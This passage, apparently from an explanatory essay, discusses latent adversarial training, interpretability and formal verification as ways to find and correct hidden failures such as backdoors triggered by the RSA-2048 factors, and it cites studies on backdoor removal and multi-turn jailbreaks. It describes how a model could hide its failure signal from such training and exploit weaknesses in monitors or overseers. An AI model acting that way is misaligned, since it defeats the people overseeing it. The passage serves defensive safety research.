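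This is the formula for ordinary adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the model's internal state instead of its input. Suppose the RSA-2048 model has an internal signal that is normally 0, becomes 1 when the factors appear, and causes bad behaviour when it exceeds 0.5. The adversary can't write an input that raises the signal, but it can add 0.6 to the signal directly. The model then misbehaves during training, and training can correct the misbehaviour even though nobody has found the factors.

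The method assumes that a permitted change can produce the dangerous state. With a limit of 0.4, the adversary in this example would miss that state. If the model used 10 for the signal and 5 for the threshold, even a change of 0.6 would be too small. A much larger limit would let the adversary push a safe model into states that no real input could cause, and training would penalise the model for failures that do not matter.

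A model could also scramble the signal and spread it over many parts of the network, so that only a very large change would have the same effect as the factors. Conversely, a safe model may need to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and an adversary that can alter its activations might turn that ability into bad behaviour.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, found that models trained with this method usually resisted new attacks better, and performed better on clean data, than models given ordinary adversarial training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) aimed the internal attacks at particular kinds of harmful behaviour, which improved resistance to jailbreaks with far less computation than R2D2 needed. Their approach also helped to remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, the nearest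 practical counterpart to the RSA-2048 problem.

However, researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and nothing in the models' earlier training had favoured hiding them from this kind of training. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) later tested several jailbreak defences, including a model trained with the method. Human attackers who used several messages succeeded much more often than automated attacks that used only one. Training a model to withstand changes to its activations therefore did not make it robust to every input.

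### Looking inside the model and proving its behaviour

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents, could help an adversary decide where to search for failures. It could also let developers count a harmless answer as a failure, and correct the model, when the reasoning behind the answer would lead to harm in another situation.

Christiano thinks this might work for the failures that worry him most, because a model that competently pursues the wrong goal needs skills it can only have acquired by using them in training. The relevant parts of the network should therefore be active on training data, where researchers can study them without producing the input that triggers the failure. This assumes that researchers can recognise what those parts are doing, and that training against the failures the tools reveal does not leave only failures the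 tools miss. The experiments with monitors in programming tasks showed that training against one monitor can make others less reliable.

A more capable overseer may not solve this problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even superhuman game-playing systems have been highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. If the overseer has weaknesses, the model may learn to exploit them instead of becoming safer.

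Verification would avoid the need to search for failures. A proof that a model never misbehaves would cover inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048, whether or not anyone knows them. But proofs about large networks are extremely hard to obtain, and they require a precise definition of misbehaviour. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition and proving that the faster model satisfies it. This works only if the slow model is reliable in every case, and checking against it could take a lot of computation.

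Song and colleagues' experiment shows how much the definition of an adversarial example matters. The certificate for the digit classifier they attacked was correct, but it covered only small changes to existing digits. Their attack used a generator to draw new digits, so it did not refute the certificate.
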